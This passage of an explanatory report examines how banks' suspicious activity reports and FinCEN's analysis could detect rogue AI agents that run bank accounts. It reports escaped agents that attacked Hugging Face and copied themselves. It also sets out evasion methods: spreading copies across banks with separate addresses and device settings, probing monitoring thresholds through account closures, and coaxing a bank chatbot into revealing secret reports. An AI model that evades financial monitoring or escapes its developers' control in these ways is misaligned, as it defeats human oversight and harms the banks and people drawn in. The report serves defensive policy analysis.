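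British law also has an exception for disclosures made to detect, investigate or prosecute a crime. The exception depends on the purpose of the disclosure and has no list of approved recipients. A bank could use it to tell the AI Security Institute about an AI agent it suspects of a crime and about the report it filed.

Australia adopted its harm test on 31 March 2025. Before then, a firm could break the law by revealing a report to an outsider even if doing so put no investigation at risk. The new offence applies if the disclosure would, or could reasonably be expected to, prejudice an investigation. This is slightly easier to meet than the British test, under which prejudice must be "likely", so an Australian bank can disclose slightly less.

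EU rules allow the least disclosure. The ban covers the customer and "other third persons", applies without proof of harm, and starts while the bank is still assessing the activity. Exceptions exist for the authorities and for some sharing between financial firms, but none is designed for an AI developer. A bank in Frankfurt could probably send a hosting company an IP address and a time, subject to European data protection law. It would have to avoid suggesting that it was examining the account for money laundering, which might make the message less convincing.

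UK rules give a bank the most freedom to mention a report in its warning. But a developer or hosting company mostly needs times, addresses and a description of what the software did. The American rule permits a warning limited to those facts at least as freely, and the bank can tell more easily in advance whether the warning is legal.

### Why the reports are secret

FinCEN says SARs must stay secret because disclosure could tip off suspects, discourage firms from filing and endanger the people who file. Secrecy also protects the people named in the reports. FinCEN describes SARs as generally "unproven reports of possible violations", and a customer whose name leaked could lose a job or a reputation over a payment with an innocent explanation.

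If no human controls the account, the case for protecting investigations changes. Police usually want a suspect to continue unaware while they gather evidence for a trial. Nobody can put a rogue agent on trial, so investigators will care more about finding its servers and stopping it. Waiting could be risky, because each week gives the agent time to earn more money and perhaps copy itself. This is a good reason to tell the hosting company quickly, though the investigation should still be kept secret from the agent.

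Filers would have less to fear from an agent in some ways, because it has no legal standing to sue the bank and can't physically confront an employee. But it might attack the bank's computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's. People connected to the agent can also sue. A nominee might well do so if the bank told an AI company that a machine controlled the account, especially if the bank was wrong.

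The argument for protecting innocent people weakens only if the customer is wholly invented. Otherwise the SAR is likely to name a victim of identity theft, a nominee who misunderstood the job, or a freelancer the agent paid for honest work. These people may need more protection than an ordinary suspect, because they are less likely to have done anything wrong.

An exception to SAR secrecy for accounts with no human behind them would be hard to apply, because a bank would seldom know which accounts qualified. An employee who mistook a human fraudster's account for an agent's could warn the fraudster. A rule based on the kind of information shared would be safer, since a login time and an IP address reveal the same limited facts whoever owns the account. American law already comes close to this. Caution, or having no reason to call, is more likely than a legal ban to keep a bank from sharing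 those facts with a developer.

### Warning a customer that is software

Tipping-off rules are based on the assumption that a customer would change their behaviour after a warning, but some software would not. For example, a simple program that pays for a server every Friday will keep paying until the balance runs out, even if someone discloses the SAR to it.

A more capable agent could make better use of a warning than most people. It could empty the account within seconds, delete its records and move to another server. It could also alert other agents, perhaps through a message board like the one OpenAI's agents built. A human launderer who learned of a report on Friday might not reach an accomplice until Monday.

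Suppose an AI agent asks a bank's support chat about a delayed payment, and an employee replies that the bank has filed a SAR. That reply should count as a prohibited disclosure, because the regulation forbids disclosing a SAR to anyone outside the permitted list. The statute is less clear. It forbids notifying "any person involved in the transaction", and an AI agent isn't a person in law, so someone could argue that the employee had notified no person. But if the agent worked for a human customer, that customer could also read the chat.

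The support chat might also be automated, in which case an AI agent could query a chatbot about a secret report. It would be safest to give the chatbot no access to SAR information. If the bank only instructed the chatbot not to mention SARs, an agent might still extract the information by rephrasing the question many times.

### When the bank closes the account

A bank can also reveal its suspicion without mentioning a SAR, by closing the account. The BSA doesn't require this. The American Banker opinion article *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* says that for about 25 years, banks could file repeated SARs on a customer and keep the account open. It argues that FinCEN's October 2025 guidance on repeat reports pushes banks to reduce the risk instead, by demanding documents, limiting transactions, freezing the account or closing it.

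FinCEN's guidance doesn't tell banks to close accounts, so this is a prediction about how they will react. According to the article, ordinary retail customers are likely to be affected first, because they bring in less money than wealthy private clients and banks have fewer ways to manage the risk they pose. A rogue agent's account would probably be in that group. Its bank would lose little income by closing it and would have no long relationship with the customer to preserve.

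Closing an account doesn't break the secrecy rule. Banks close accounts for many reasons, including inactivity and unprofitability, so a closure doesn't prove that a SAR exists. But if the closure comes a week after a large transfer and a list of questions from the bank, the customer can easily guess that the bank filed one.

An agent could also use account closures to learn how the bank's monitoring works. With ten accounts, it could send a different size or pattern of payment through each and see which accounts stayed open. Human criminals do this too, but an agent could test more patiently and keep complete records. After a few rounds, it might have a fair idea of the bank's thresholds, even though the bank had kept every SAR secret.

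The bank could make the results harder to interpret by waiting a few weeks before closing an account. Law enforcement can also ask the bank in writing to keep an account open, and federal law gives the bank some protection if it agrees. Keeping the account open works well when investigators want to see where the money goes. But if the money pays for the agent's servers, the bank would be helping to keep the agent running while investigators watched.

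The problem is more awkward for British banks, because a bank that moves money it suspects is criminal may commit an offence unless it first asks the National Crime Agency for consent. The agency has seven working days to reply, and the customer sees only that a payment hasn't gone through. Mishcon de Reya describes the "difficult tension" for professionals who can't explain such a delay to a client. A person might blame the bank's computers for a day or two, but an agent that checked the payment every minute would notice the delay almost immediately.

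A British bank that is ending its relationship with a customer can return a balance below a set limit without asking for the consent it would otherwise need, provided it has done the required identity checks. If an agent had passed those checks under a false name, the bank could lawfully close the account and send the balance wherever the agent asked. The agent could then immediately apply to another bank.

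## Who can search the reports and find a pattern

An agent that can replace a closed account can also run several accounts at once. Suppose copies of one agent run twenty accounts at twenty American banks, each under a different false name. Every copy sells freelance work and rents servers from the same cloud company. Each bank sees only one slightly odd freelancer. Someone would have to compare several of the accounts to notice that their holders use the same cloud company and behave alike.

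### Looking up a name or finding a pattern

An investigator who already suspects someone can look up the name and get every report that mentions it. But a search for one of the agent's false names would return any reports on that account and miss those on the other nineteen. To discover an unknown pattern, an investigator has to search without a name for reports that resemble one another.

FinCEN's database is better suited to looking up particular people than to finding patterns. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) reports that people with access retrieve records by personal identifier. FinCEN officials gave a similar account to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) explains that investigators search for a name, a date of birth or another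 identifying detail.

The best evidence on how common each kind of search is comes from an older survey of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, covering 2015 to 2018. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations had used BSA reports in that work. Only 41% had used the reports to analyse criminal trends separately from a case. Trend analysis includes counting known kinds of crime, so the share looking for something new was probably lower.

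The imbalance is similar among IRS tax investigators. They searched BSA data in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*, but few of those cases had started from a filing.

### What the twenty accounts share

The copies would probably leave several common traces, which different organisations hold.

| Shared trace | Who holds it | Does it reach FinCEN? |
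|---|---|---|
| Device details, such as browser settings | Each bank, for its own customer; perhaps a fraud-detection company that serves several of the banks | Only if the filer adds them |
| Internet address of the logins | Each bank; the hosting company | If the filer fills in the IP address field |
| Postal address, phone number or email | Each bank | Usually, with the subject's details |
| Payments for servers | Each bank sees the cloud company's name; the cloud company knows which hosting account each payment was for | The company's name, perhaps |
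| Timing of payments | Each bank; the operators of payment networks, across many banks | Dates, but times only if the filer adds them |
| Use of an AI model | The model's developer, if the copies use a commercial service | No |

The cloud company may have the best evidence. If twenty apparently unconnected people pay for one hosting account, the company's billing records list all twenty. A bank sees only that its customer paid a well-known technology company, as millions of others do. But the cloud company has no duty to file SARs and little reason to investigate a customer whose bills are always paid.

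A careful agent could fairly cheaply give each copy its own hosting account, internet address and device settings. Timing might be harder to disguise, because the copies would have to avoid starting work or paying bills on the same schedule. Shared timing is also one of the hardest traces to use, since no single bank could see the pattern.

### One bank

A bank knows more about a customer's account than any later observer will. It can question the customer, block the agent or close the account, as well as file a SAR.

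If all twenty accounts were at this bank, its security team might connect them within minutes through a shared device. When each account is at a different bank, no bank has a second account to compare. So an agent that spreads its money across banks to limit its losses also hides the connection, whether or not it intends to.

### Banks sharing under section 314(b)

Financial institutions can share suspicions under section 314(b) only if they first register with FinCEN. Registration is voluntary, and the sharing must be for the purpose of identifying possible money laundering or terrorist activity. More than 7,200 institutions were registered in fiscal 2025, including about 4,500 banks, credit unions and similar institutions.

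Far fewer institutions, about 1,690, mentioned section 314(b) in a SAR narrative that year. They did so in about 65,480 reports, or 1.4% of all SARs. These figures understate sharing, because two banks may talk and conclude that nothing is wrong, or file a report without mentioning the conversation. Even so, most reports probably come from one firm working alone.

Only about 380 money services businesses had registered for the sharing scheme, although such businesses filed 1.26 million SARs, more than a quarter of the total. This group includes crypto exchanges and many payment services. Participation is therefore lowest in a part of the financial system that AI agents may well be more likely to use.

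When money moves between two banks, each knows which bank to ask about it. If the designer's account forwards money to an account at another registered bank, the first bank can ask the second what it knows about the recipient. The twenty freelancers never pay each other, so their banks have no reason to contact one another.

Associations of financial institutions can register too, and FinCEN counted about 15 of them. An association could collect login addresses from suspicious accounts at all its members and look for repeats. This might reveal the twenty accounts even if no one suspected an AI agent. The legal basis for doing this would be stronger if the agent had used stolen identities, because FinCEN's June 2026 clarification covers suspected fraud. It would be weaker if the accounts were in the names of willing nominees and received honestly earned money.

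### FinCEN's analysts

FinCEN receives every SAR, 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. It can compare accounts at banks that have never shared information with each other, but it sees only the accounts that banks report and the details that filers include.

Suppose each of the twenty banks independently has a one-in-ten chance of reporting its account. Both the rate and the independence are assumed for illustration, and the rate is probably too high for accounts this quiet. FinCEN would then have about a 61% chance of getting at least two reports, the minimum for finding a connection. If only half of the reports include the login's internet address, the chance that two or more contain it falls to about 26%. In reality the copies would behave alike, so banks with similar monitoring software would tend to report many of them or none.

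FinCEN uses automated rules to screen reports rather than relying on people to read them in order. Its then director, Shasky Calvery (2015), told a conference that more than a hundred rules screened each day's filings. Some checked filings against watchlists of known suspects. Others weighted several features of a report and flagged combinations that suggested a crime, which could identify people not yet under investigation. The rules produced more than 250 findings a day from about 55,000 filings of all kinds. The volume has since grown to about 88,000 a day, according to Treasury OIG, and FinCEN has presumably changed its rules.

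The weighted rules could find an unknown agent, but FinCEN seems to build them from known examples. In a healthcare fraud case, it found that corrupt cheque-cashing businesses were helping the fraudsters, and used the behaviour of known ones to write a rule to find similar businesses elsewhere. To do the same for AI agents, FinCEN would first need a few accounts that it knew agents had run. It could get these from a developer's investigation of an escaped agent, or from a bank that had caught an agent using an account.

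Once FinCEN recognises a pattern, it can ask banks to look for it. In May 2014 it published an advisory on funnel accounts, which receive cash deposits in one area that someone quickly withdraws in another. Shasky Calvery said that 123 SARs mentioned them in 2012 and 2013, and nearly 10,000 did in 2014. Banks might have filed some of those reports anyway, using different words, but a common name makes them much easier to find in the database.

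In fiscal 2025 FinCEN gave about 540 analytical reports to law enforcement and other customers. It doesn't say how many were requested and how many came from its analysts' own discoveries. Its stated priorities for the year included cartels, Iran, child sexual exploitation and fraud, so accounts that are unusual mainly because they have no apparent owner seem unlikely to get much attention.

The Treasury Department has asked for $6 million and four staff for FinCEN's use of AI and advanced analytics in fiscal 2027, partly to help identify fraud and scams. A current language model could read every SAR narrative filed in a year and pick out descriptions of automation, whether the filer wrote "bot", "script" or "AI assistant". The computing would probably cost far less than $6 million. FinCEN would still have to decide to run that search, and the model couldn't find login details that banks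 left out of their reports.

FinCEN also keeps a register of company owners. It would probably be of little use even if the twenty accounts belonged to companies, because exemptions now cover about 99% of entities, according to GAO.

FinCEN can pass its findings to police, ask a foreign FIU for help, warn banks, or order firms in a particular area to report more, but it can't arrest anyone or switch off a server. For the twenty accounts, the most effective option could be to warn banks and list the shared internet addresses, since each bank could then check its own logs for them.

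### Police and security agencies

In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to FinCEN's search tool, BSA Search, and their staff ran about 2.5 million searches on it. Some federal agencies also have what FinCEN calls integrated access, which lets them bring BSA data into their own systems. They ran another 61.4 million searches that way, about 96% of the total of more than 63.9 million. Many of these may be automatic checks, because people typing in names seem unlikely to account for so many.

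The agencies with integrated access are best placed to find the twenty accounts. They can combine SARs with their own files, which FinCEN's tool doesn't allow, and run more complex analyses. Treasury OIG counted 11 such agencies in 2019, with about 35,000 users in total, and GAO counted nine in March 2023.

The FBI searches the reports most extensively. Its officials told GAO that one system electronically searches every BSA report and uses data analytics to identify new cases. A second system checks each month for reports relevant to open cases and emails the results to the agents working on them.

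This suggests how an investigator might realistically find the twenty accounts. If an AI agent broke into a company and the FBI got the internet addresses it used, the FBI could search SARs for those addresses and find a freelancer whose bank had reported a login from one of them. This would still be a lookup, but by address instead of by name, and it could return several of the twenty accounts at once. It would work only if the agent had reused the addresses and the banks had recorded them in their reports.

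A single SAR can also lead to much better evidence. Banks must give law enforcement the documents behind a SAR on request, without a subpoena. If a filer left out the login records, an investigator who found the report suspicious could ask for them. The investigator would then see the 32-second intervals missing from the shorter report on the designer's account.

Some officials read SARs without a suspect in mind. Review teams of federal, state and local officers cover all 94 federal judicial districts, and according to IRS investigators they meet monthly to go through reports from their areas. An experienced officer might notice a freelancer who never buys food. But the twenty false names could have addresses all over the country, so each team might see one report or none.

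Three of the six agencies in GAO's study also ran regular searches for particular crimes, often by keyword. Officials at two agencies said these searches worked less well because banks used different terms. For the same reason, investigators had no systematic way to find reports of human trafficking until 2018, when the SAR form added a category for it.

If the agent uses stolen identities, the victims are likely to contact local police, but few departments can search SARs directly. Less than 1% of local law enforcement agencies had direct access in 2018, and 21 of the 50 largest local police departments had none. Agencies without access can ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search for them, but GAO estimated that only 4% to 8% of state and local police departments did so that year. Victims in different towns might therefore each file a police report that no one connects to a SAR.

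### Asking every bank about a name

Law enforcement agencies can also search banks' own records, not just SARs. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, an agency can ask FinCEN to send a suspect's details to thousands of financial institutions, which must check whether they have dealt with that suspect. FinCEN generally sends these requests every two weeks, and institutions have 14 days to report any matches.

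In fiscal 2025, 114 law enforcement agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects. FinCEN contacted 13,887 institutions and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine for each subject. Such requests are an effective way to find accounts that no bank has reported, provided the investigator knows whom to ask about.

Like any other lookup, a request about one false name would find that name's account and perhaps others opened with the same stolen identity, but it would miss the other nineteen of the twenty accounts, which are under different names. The subject must also be reasonably suspected, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering, so an otherwise unremarkable freelancer with a strange login pattern would probably not qualify.

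### The argument over searching without a suspect

To find an unknown AI agent, an investigator would have to search reports about many people whom nobody suspects of being AI agents. Most accounts that look automated belong to people who use software, so the search would turn up bookkeepers, disabled customers and people whose AI assistants pay their bills.

Some members of Congress already object to broad searches of this kind. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, reports in *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans' bank accounts* that lawmakers asked GAO to investigate whether FinCEN and the FBI use SARs to "facilitate dragnet searches that sweep up unsuspicious American customers". This is an allegation, but the worry is reasonable because a false match could bring an innocent person to the attention of the police, and the secrecy rules would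 stop the bank from telling that person why.

The Treasury inspector general's audit gives the critics some support. It found that FinCEN hadn't documented why it began giving agencies complete copies of the data, and hadn't rechecked whether the agencies still needed them. FinCEN accepted the findings and said it now requires a reassessment every five years. When the inspector general's office reported in February 2026, a further audit of how FinCEN monitors the use of the data was still to come.

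Searching for shared technical details would be less intrusive than searching for odd behaviour, because twenty accounts with different names and one internet address are more unusual than twenty accounts that are active at night. But a search for shared details would be more likely to miss an agent that had given each copy its own address.

### Foreign financial intelligence units

If ten of the twenty accounts were in Europe, FinCEN and its European counterparts would each have only part of the record, and one would have to contact another through the Egmont Group.

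In fiscal 2025 FinCEN answered 1,115 requests from foreign units and made 539 of its own. It also volunteered information to other units 359 times, a small number compared with the millions of SARs it received. A request normally needs a subject, so this channel too works best for known suspects. Volunteering information could help more with an unfamiliar pattern, but an analyst would first have to recognise the pattern and guess which countries might find the information useful.

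Countries can cooperate quickly when there is an obvious victim. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program works with foreign FIUs to recover money that cybercriminals have stolen. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it, and foreign partners froze half. An agent that raised money by taking over accounts could lose it this way, but the process would not start for income an agent had earned, because there would be no victim to report it.

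### How many reports anyone reads

In December 2019 FinCEN said that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. Its system can show whether someone with direct access has viewed or downloaded a report, but people don't necessarily read what they download, and GAO later explained that a user can download up to 5,000 reports in a session. But investigators can also see some details in a list of search results without opening the report, and much of the searching takes place in agencies' own systems. The share of reports that a person had read could therefore be higher or lower than 60%.

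GAO's study of cash reports gives a much lower figure. Law enforcement used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from fiscal 2014 to 2023. This figure shouldn't be applied to SARs, because currency transaction reports cover mostly lawful cash transactions and investigators find SARs more relevant.

Police act on far fewer SARs than they open. The Bank Policy Institute's survey found a 4% follow-up rate for 2017, but this counts only cases where police contacted the bank, so it misses any reports that helped without such contact. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies usually don't record how useful the reports are, so nobody can work out a reliable overall figure.

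European figures are older. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the EU led to further investigation, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. The UK, then a member, filed a large part of the total. In 2018 a FATF evaluation criticised the UK for giving its FIU too few staff and too little analytical capability. The British FIU leaves much of the analysis to police forces and other agencies, so one person is less likely to see reports from several parts of the country.

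These figures all measure whether someone opened or followed up on individual reports. If twenty investigators each read one report about the agent, found nothing worth pursuing and closed the file, all twenty reports would count as reviewed.

### Whether AI safety bodies have access

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would be a natural place to take a suspicious pattern of logins, but it isn't clear whether CAISI can see any SARs. FinCEN describes the 464 agencies with access to its search tool as law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies. Its review of fiscal 2025 doesn't name them all or mention CAISI.

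CAISI would be an unusual member of that group. An agency that wants access must show a need that fits the purposes of the BSA and sign an agreement with FinCEN. GAO found that when FinCEN assessed law enforcement agencies, its criteria included the number of staff and the number of likely searches. FinCEN rejected about 39% of the 103 applications it received from 2015 to 2018. A small technical body that would search only occasionally might not do well on those criteria.

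It is also unclear whether the UK's AI Security Institute could get access to the reports. The institute belongs to the government's science and technology department, while the British FIU is part of the National Crime Agency. The crime agency has broad legal powers to share information for fighting crime, so it could probably share reports with the institute without a new law. Sharing reports about an agent that had broken no law would be harder to justify.

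An AI safety body might be able to help without seeing SARs, by telling FinCEN what distinguishes an agent's logins and payments from a person's. FinCEN could then search for those signs itself. Through its FinCEN Exchange programme, it already meets banks, other private companies and police to discuss particular threats. One topic in fiscal 2025 was the use of technology against fraud and scams. A session on agent-run accounts could include AI developers and cloud companies, which hold several of the traces that link the twenty accounts, without giving any of them a confidential report.

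## How confidential reports become public information

The secrecy rules keep nearly everyone from reading a SAR, but they let FinCEN publish what it learns from many SARs together. It does this through alerts, trend analyses and online statistics. Court cases and occasional leaks reveal more about particular accounts. The public therefore learns something from SARs, though it is less clear whether they would reveal anything about AI agents. The closest precedent is an alert about deepfakes.

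### The deepfake alert

On 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024) warned financial institutions that criminals were using AI-generated media to defraud them and their customers. Since 2023, it had seen an increase in SARs describing suspected deepfakes. The alert introduced a key term for such reports. Before then, bank employees had presumably described the forgeries in their own words, but FinCEN still noticed the pattern.

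FinCEN disclosed many details from the reports. Criminals had used generative AI to alter or produce images of driving licences and passports, which they combined with stolen or invented personal details. Some had opened accounts and used them to launder money from cheque fraud, loan fraud and online scams. Banks often discovered the forgeries only when they rechecked the documents customers had submitted when opening their accounts. A reverse image search might then show that the photo came from an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

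This is the best evidence that SARs can alert the public to a new use of AI. The warning took between ten months and almost two years, depending on when in 2023 the increase began. But FinCEN didn't say, even roughly, how many reports it had seen. It also drew on news stories and information from law enforcement, and didn't always separate these from what banks had reported.

An AI agent would be harder to notice than a deepfake. An employee can see a forged licence in the customer's file, and it is a good reason to suspect a crime. Software that pays bills is neither visible nor suspicious in itself. Bank employees also had one familiar word for deepfakes, while they might call an agent a bot, a script or an assistant. The Treasury was also already looking for AI risks in 2024. It had published a report on them that March in response to an executive order, and FinCEN described the alert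 as part of the same effort.

Still, a bank that follows the 2024 alert might catch a rogue agent by accident. FinCEN listed nine warning signs, including rapid transactions from a new account, device data that doesn't fit the customer's documents, and AI-generated text in the customer's answers. It also told banks to look for apparent coordination among similar accounts, which could be a sign of several copies of an agent at one bank. The bank would then probably file its report under "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD", and anyone who later searched for that term would find the report among those on human fraudsters.

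### What followed the alert

FinCEN still refers banks to the deepfake alert. In a reminder about romance and investment scams, FinCEN (2026) listed it among the places to find key terms and filing instructions. The July 2026 alert on student-aid fraud cites the deepfake alert in a footnote on synthetic identities.

But two years later, there seems to be no public count of the reports that used the key term. FinCEN's list of statistical studies, *Financial Trend Analyses*, had none on deepfakes as of June 2026, and the two studies published that summer are about other crimes. The public has known since 2024 that banks report deepfakes, but still doesn't know how often they do or whether the problem is growing.

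The student-aid alert also shows that a mention of AI in an alert may not come from SARs. FinCEN wrote that fraud rings may use chatbots to do coursework for fake students, but its source was an Associated Press story from June 2025, published 13 months before the alert. Banks may have reported the same thing, though a bank only sees the refund arrive in an account and has no obvious way to know whether a chatbot did the coursework.

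### Trend analyses and their delays

Section 6206 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires FinCEN to periodically publish information on threats and trends from BSA filings. Mondaq's *Has Ransomware Peaked* places this requirement in section 5318(g) of the U.S. Code, the same subsection that forbids banks to reveal a SAR. FinCEN meets the requirement with its financial trend analyses. It had published ten by September 2024, according to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2024).

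These analyses can be specific. FinCEN's *Human Smuggling* (2026) describes an account that received small payments from more than 30 people. The customer moved the money into savings and withdrew it in amounts just too small to trigger a cash report. The bank counted more than 500 suspicious transactions, worth about $68,000, between March and July 2023. FinCEN named neither the bank nor the customer. A similar description of an account run by software, including the intervals between payments, would be useful to outside researchers and needn't identify anyone.

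The main drawback is the delay. The table counts it from calendar month to calendar month for some of FinCEN's analyses.

| Subject | Period of filings | Published | Months after period began | Months after period ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | January to June 2021 | October 2021 | 9 | 4 |
| Identity-related activity | 2021 | January 2024 | 36 | 25 |
| Crypto in online child sexual exploitation and human trafficking | January 2020 to December 2021 | February 2024 | 49 | 26 |
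| Elder financial exploitation | June 2022 to June 2023 | April 2024 | 22 | 10 |
| Cheque fraud from stolen mail | February to August 2023 | September 2024 | 19 | 13 |
| Chinese money laundering networks | 2020 to 2024 | August 2025 | 67 | 8 |
| Human smuggling | 2023 to 2025 | August 2026 | 43 | 8 |
| Crypto investment scams | September 2023 to December 2025 | September 2026 | 36 | 9 |

FinCEN published the smuggling analysis on 13 August 2026, according to Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026). By then, the oldest reports in the analysis were more than three and a half years old. The transactions could be older, because FinCEN selects reports by filing date and banks sometimes describe several years of activity in one report.

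Part of the delay comes from the choice of a long study period, which shows changes over time but means the oldest data is very old by the time of publication. FinCEN can work faster. On 22 December 2022, it released an analysis of Russian oligarchs' financial activity during that year. The government had an obvious reason to hurry, because Russia had invaded Ukraine in February.

A three-year delay would matter more for AI agents than it does for smuggling. Smugglers have used cash and wire transfers for decades, while agents can change their methods within days, as OpenAI's escaped agents did. An analysis of how agents moved money in 2026 would probably be mainly of historical interest by 2029, although investigators could still use it to recognise old accounts.

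### Why counts begin with a label

Both of the 2026 analyses start in the month when FinCEN issued a key term for the crime. For human smuggling, at least, the start date is tied to how FinCEN selected the reports. It included 67,540 reports that used the key term from its January 2023 alert, had the "Human Smuggling" box ticked, or both. It left out reports that described a smuggler in the narrative but had neither label.

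The smuggling total therefore depends on the key term and other labels. FinCEN doesn't say how many reports it found through each label. It selected the reports by label, and only then reviewed them with software and by hand to find common patterns.

The analysis of crypto investment scams covers 33,904 reports and about $12.7 billion, according to FinCEN (2026). In these scams, which criminals call "pig butchering", a stranger befriends or courts the victim online and then recommends a fake investment. The study period starts on 8 September 2023, the day FinCEN issued its alert on the subject. FinCEN had asked banks to use the term "FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING" and to write "Pig Butchering" in the "Other" box for fraud. FinCEN doesn't explain in its press release how it chose the reports, but The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* describes the study as tied to the 2023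 alert. This count seems very likely to depend on the label too. The periods for elder exploitation and mail theft also begin in the month of an alert.

FinCEN therefore tends to count a theme only after somebody has noticed it, FinCEN has asked banks to label it, and banks have done so. Until then, there is no public total, even though the database may contain many relevant reports.

Labels can also distort the trend after counting begins. Reports of crypto investment scams grew by an average of 10.9% a month and the sums involved by 18%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies nearly $13B in suspected crypto investment scams* (2026). The scams probably became more common, but when a count starts on the day a label appears, some of the early growth is likely to come from banks learning to use the label. Reports of funnel accounts jumped in a similar way after FinCEN's 2014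 advisory.

A few firms can also have a large effect on the totals. Money services businesses filed about 97% of the smuggling reports, and three companies filed 86% of those. One filed 27,879. The total fell by 62% in 2025, and FinCEN notes that illegal border crossings also fell steeply. That is a plausible explanation, but a change to one company's monitoring rules could have caused a large fall by itself. If FinCEN ever counts reports about AI agents, a sudden rise might similarly mean only that one big bank has bought better detection software.

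In the smuggling figures, the median report from a money services business involved only $3,560. An agent earning a modest income would therefore not be too small to appear in a trend analysis, if somebody reported and labelled its account.

### How FinCEN can find unlabelled reports

FinCEN doesn't always need banks to label reports with a key term. It noticed deepfakes before they had one. Its analysis of Chinese money laundering networks covers reports filed from 2020 to 2024, but was published on 28 August 2025, the same day as its advisory on Mexican cartels' use of those networks. Banks couldn't have followed the advisory when they filed those reports, so FinCEN must have found the reports some other way.

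FinCEN can also search reports on a large scale. According to Mondaq's *Recent FinCEN Actions Signal Trump Administration's Focus on Escalating AML Enforcement*, it analysed about 87,000 SARs and more than a million cash reports for one operation, which seems to have focused on money services businesses near the southwest border.

Once FinCEN had a known example to work from, it could do something similar for AI agents, starting with reports from 2025 or earlier. It would still miss reports that never mention software.

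### Statistics with fixed categories

FinCEN's online tool, SAR Stats, lets anyone count SARs by date, place, type of firm and the boxes that filers ticked. Its data come out much sooner than the trend analyses. By March 2026, Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) had reported that firms filed more than 4.1 million SARs in 2025, about 8% more than in 2024.

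Reports about AI agents can appear in these statistics only under other categories, such as account takeovers or suspicious electronic transfers. Researchers couldn't pick them out by looking for an unexplained rise in one of those categories. The total grew by roughly 300,000 reports in 2025, so even a thousand reports about AI agents would have made up about 0.3% of the increase.

FinCEN has occasionally published information from the written narratives in SARs, not only from the checkboxes. In 2014, its SAR statistics bulletin included a short feature on Bitcoin based on those narratives. FinCEN could publish a similar feature on AI agents without changing the form, and much sooner than a full trend analysis.

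The statistics may also understate long-running activity. FinCEN's annual review gives 4.8 million SARs for fiscal 2025, about 17% more than the total that Forvis Mazars reports for the calendar year. The three-month difference in dates is unlikely to explain the gap on its own. Continuing and amended filings probably explain most of it, since Thomson Reuters writes that they add about 20% to the official count. If so, a bank that reported the same agent-run account four times would add only one report to the public statistics.

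### Court cases

Thousands of court cases each year have some connection to the reports. In fiscal 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people it had linked to BSA filings, and courts convicted 2,795, according to FinCEN. A SAR did not necessarily start each case. Even when one did, the public may not have learned of it, because prosecutors can usually prove a payment with ordinary bank records.

Court records can explain a scheme in more detail than any other official source. In one student-aid fraud described in the July 2026 alert, a woman in North Carolina recruited about 80 people as sham students, applied for aid in their names and faked their attendance. The scheme began in about 2016. Investigators searched her home and found passwords, coursework and bank account numbers. She pleaded guilty in February 2025, and a judge sentenced her in January 2026. FinCEN doesn't say whether a SAR played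 any part in the case.

A criminal case against a rogue agent would need a human defendant. Prosecutors might charge a nominee who had lied to a bank, and the evidence could then show that software controlled the account. They could also sue the property itself in a civil forfeiture case, which needs no human defendant. In 2020, for example, the US government filed *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts* to seize cryptocurrency it linked to North Korean hackers. A similar complaint could publicly describe an agent's wallets and payments, but the government would have to connect the money to a crime, so an agent that earned its money legally, such as by translating documents, would probably never appear in one.

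The public might learn about the AI assistant sooner if the designer sued her bank over the eleven transfers. Her complaint might describe the assistant within months, and she could ask for the login records. But many bank contracts send such disputes to private arbitration, and many other disputes end in confidential settlements.

Details can also emerge when FinCEN penalizes a firm, because its published orders can describe transactions that the firm should have reported. FinCEN's penalties came to more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The orders tend to appear years after the transactions, and only when a firm's failures are serious enough to punish.

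### The FinCEN Files

The largest known leak of SARs became public in September 2020. BuzzFeed News had obtained more than 2,100 reports and shared them with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which organised a joint investigation by more than 100 news outlets. The reports covered over $2 trillion in transactions. Banks had filed most of them between 2011 and 2017, three to nine years before the leak became public.

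The reports that journalists called the FinCEN Files showed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported. In about half of the reports, the bank lacked information about at least one party behind the transactions. These customers were people and shell companies, but the findings are relevant to AI agents because they show that a bank can report an account, keep it open and still not know who controls it.

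The source was Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN. Federal agents arrested Edwards in October 2018, nearly two years before the main stories appeared. Edwards pleaded guilty in January 2020 to conspiring to disclose SARs unlawfully and received a six-month prison sentence in June 2021. Edwards claimed to be a whistleblower but was still convicted.

Another leak could reveal a report about a rogue agent, but only with luck or a very well-informed source. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 4.8 million reports filed in a year were about rogue agents. A random leak of 2,100 reports from that year would have about a 4% chance of including at least one. Officials had gathered some of the FinCEN Files for congressional inquiries into Russian interference in the 2016 election, so that leak wasn't random. An official would similarly have to recognise a set of reports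 about agents before deciding to leak it.

In fiscal 2025, FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals through its whistleblower programme, which covers violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank that properly reported an agent-run account would have complied with the law, so an employee worried about the agent would have no violation to report.

### The press got there sooner

The bank sightings of October 2026 reached the public without any of these outlets. Mills reported them from conversations with people in the industry, while banks were still detecting the agents. CBS News soon brought the story to a larger audience. None of FinCEN's alerts that month was about AI agents.

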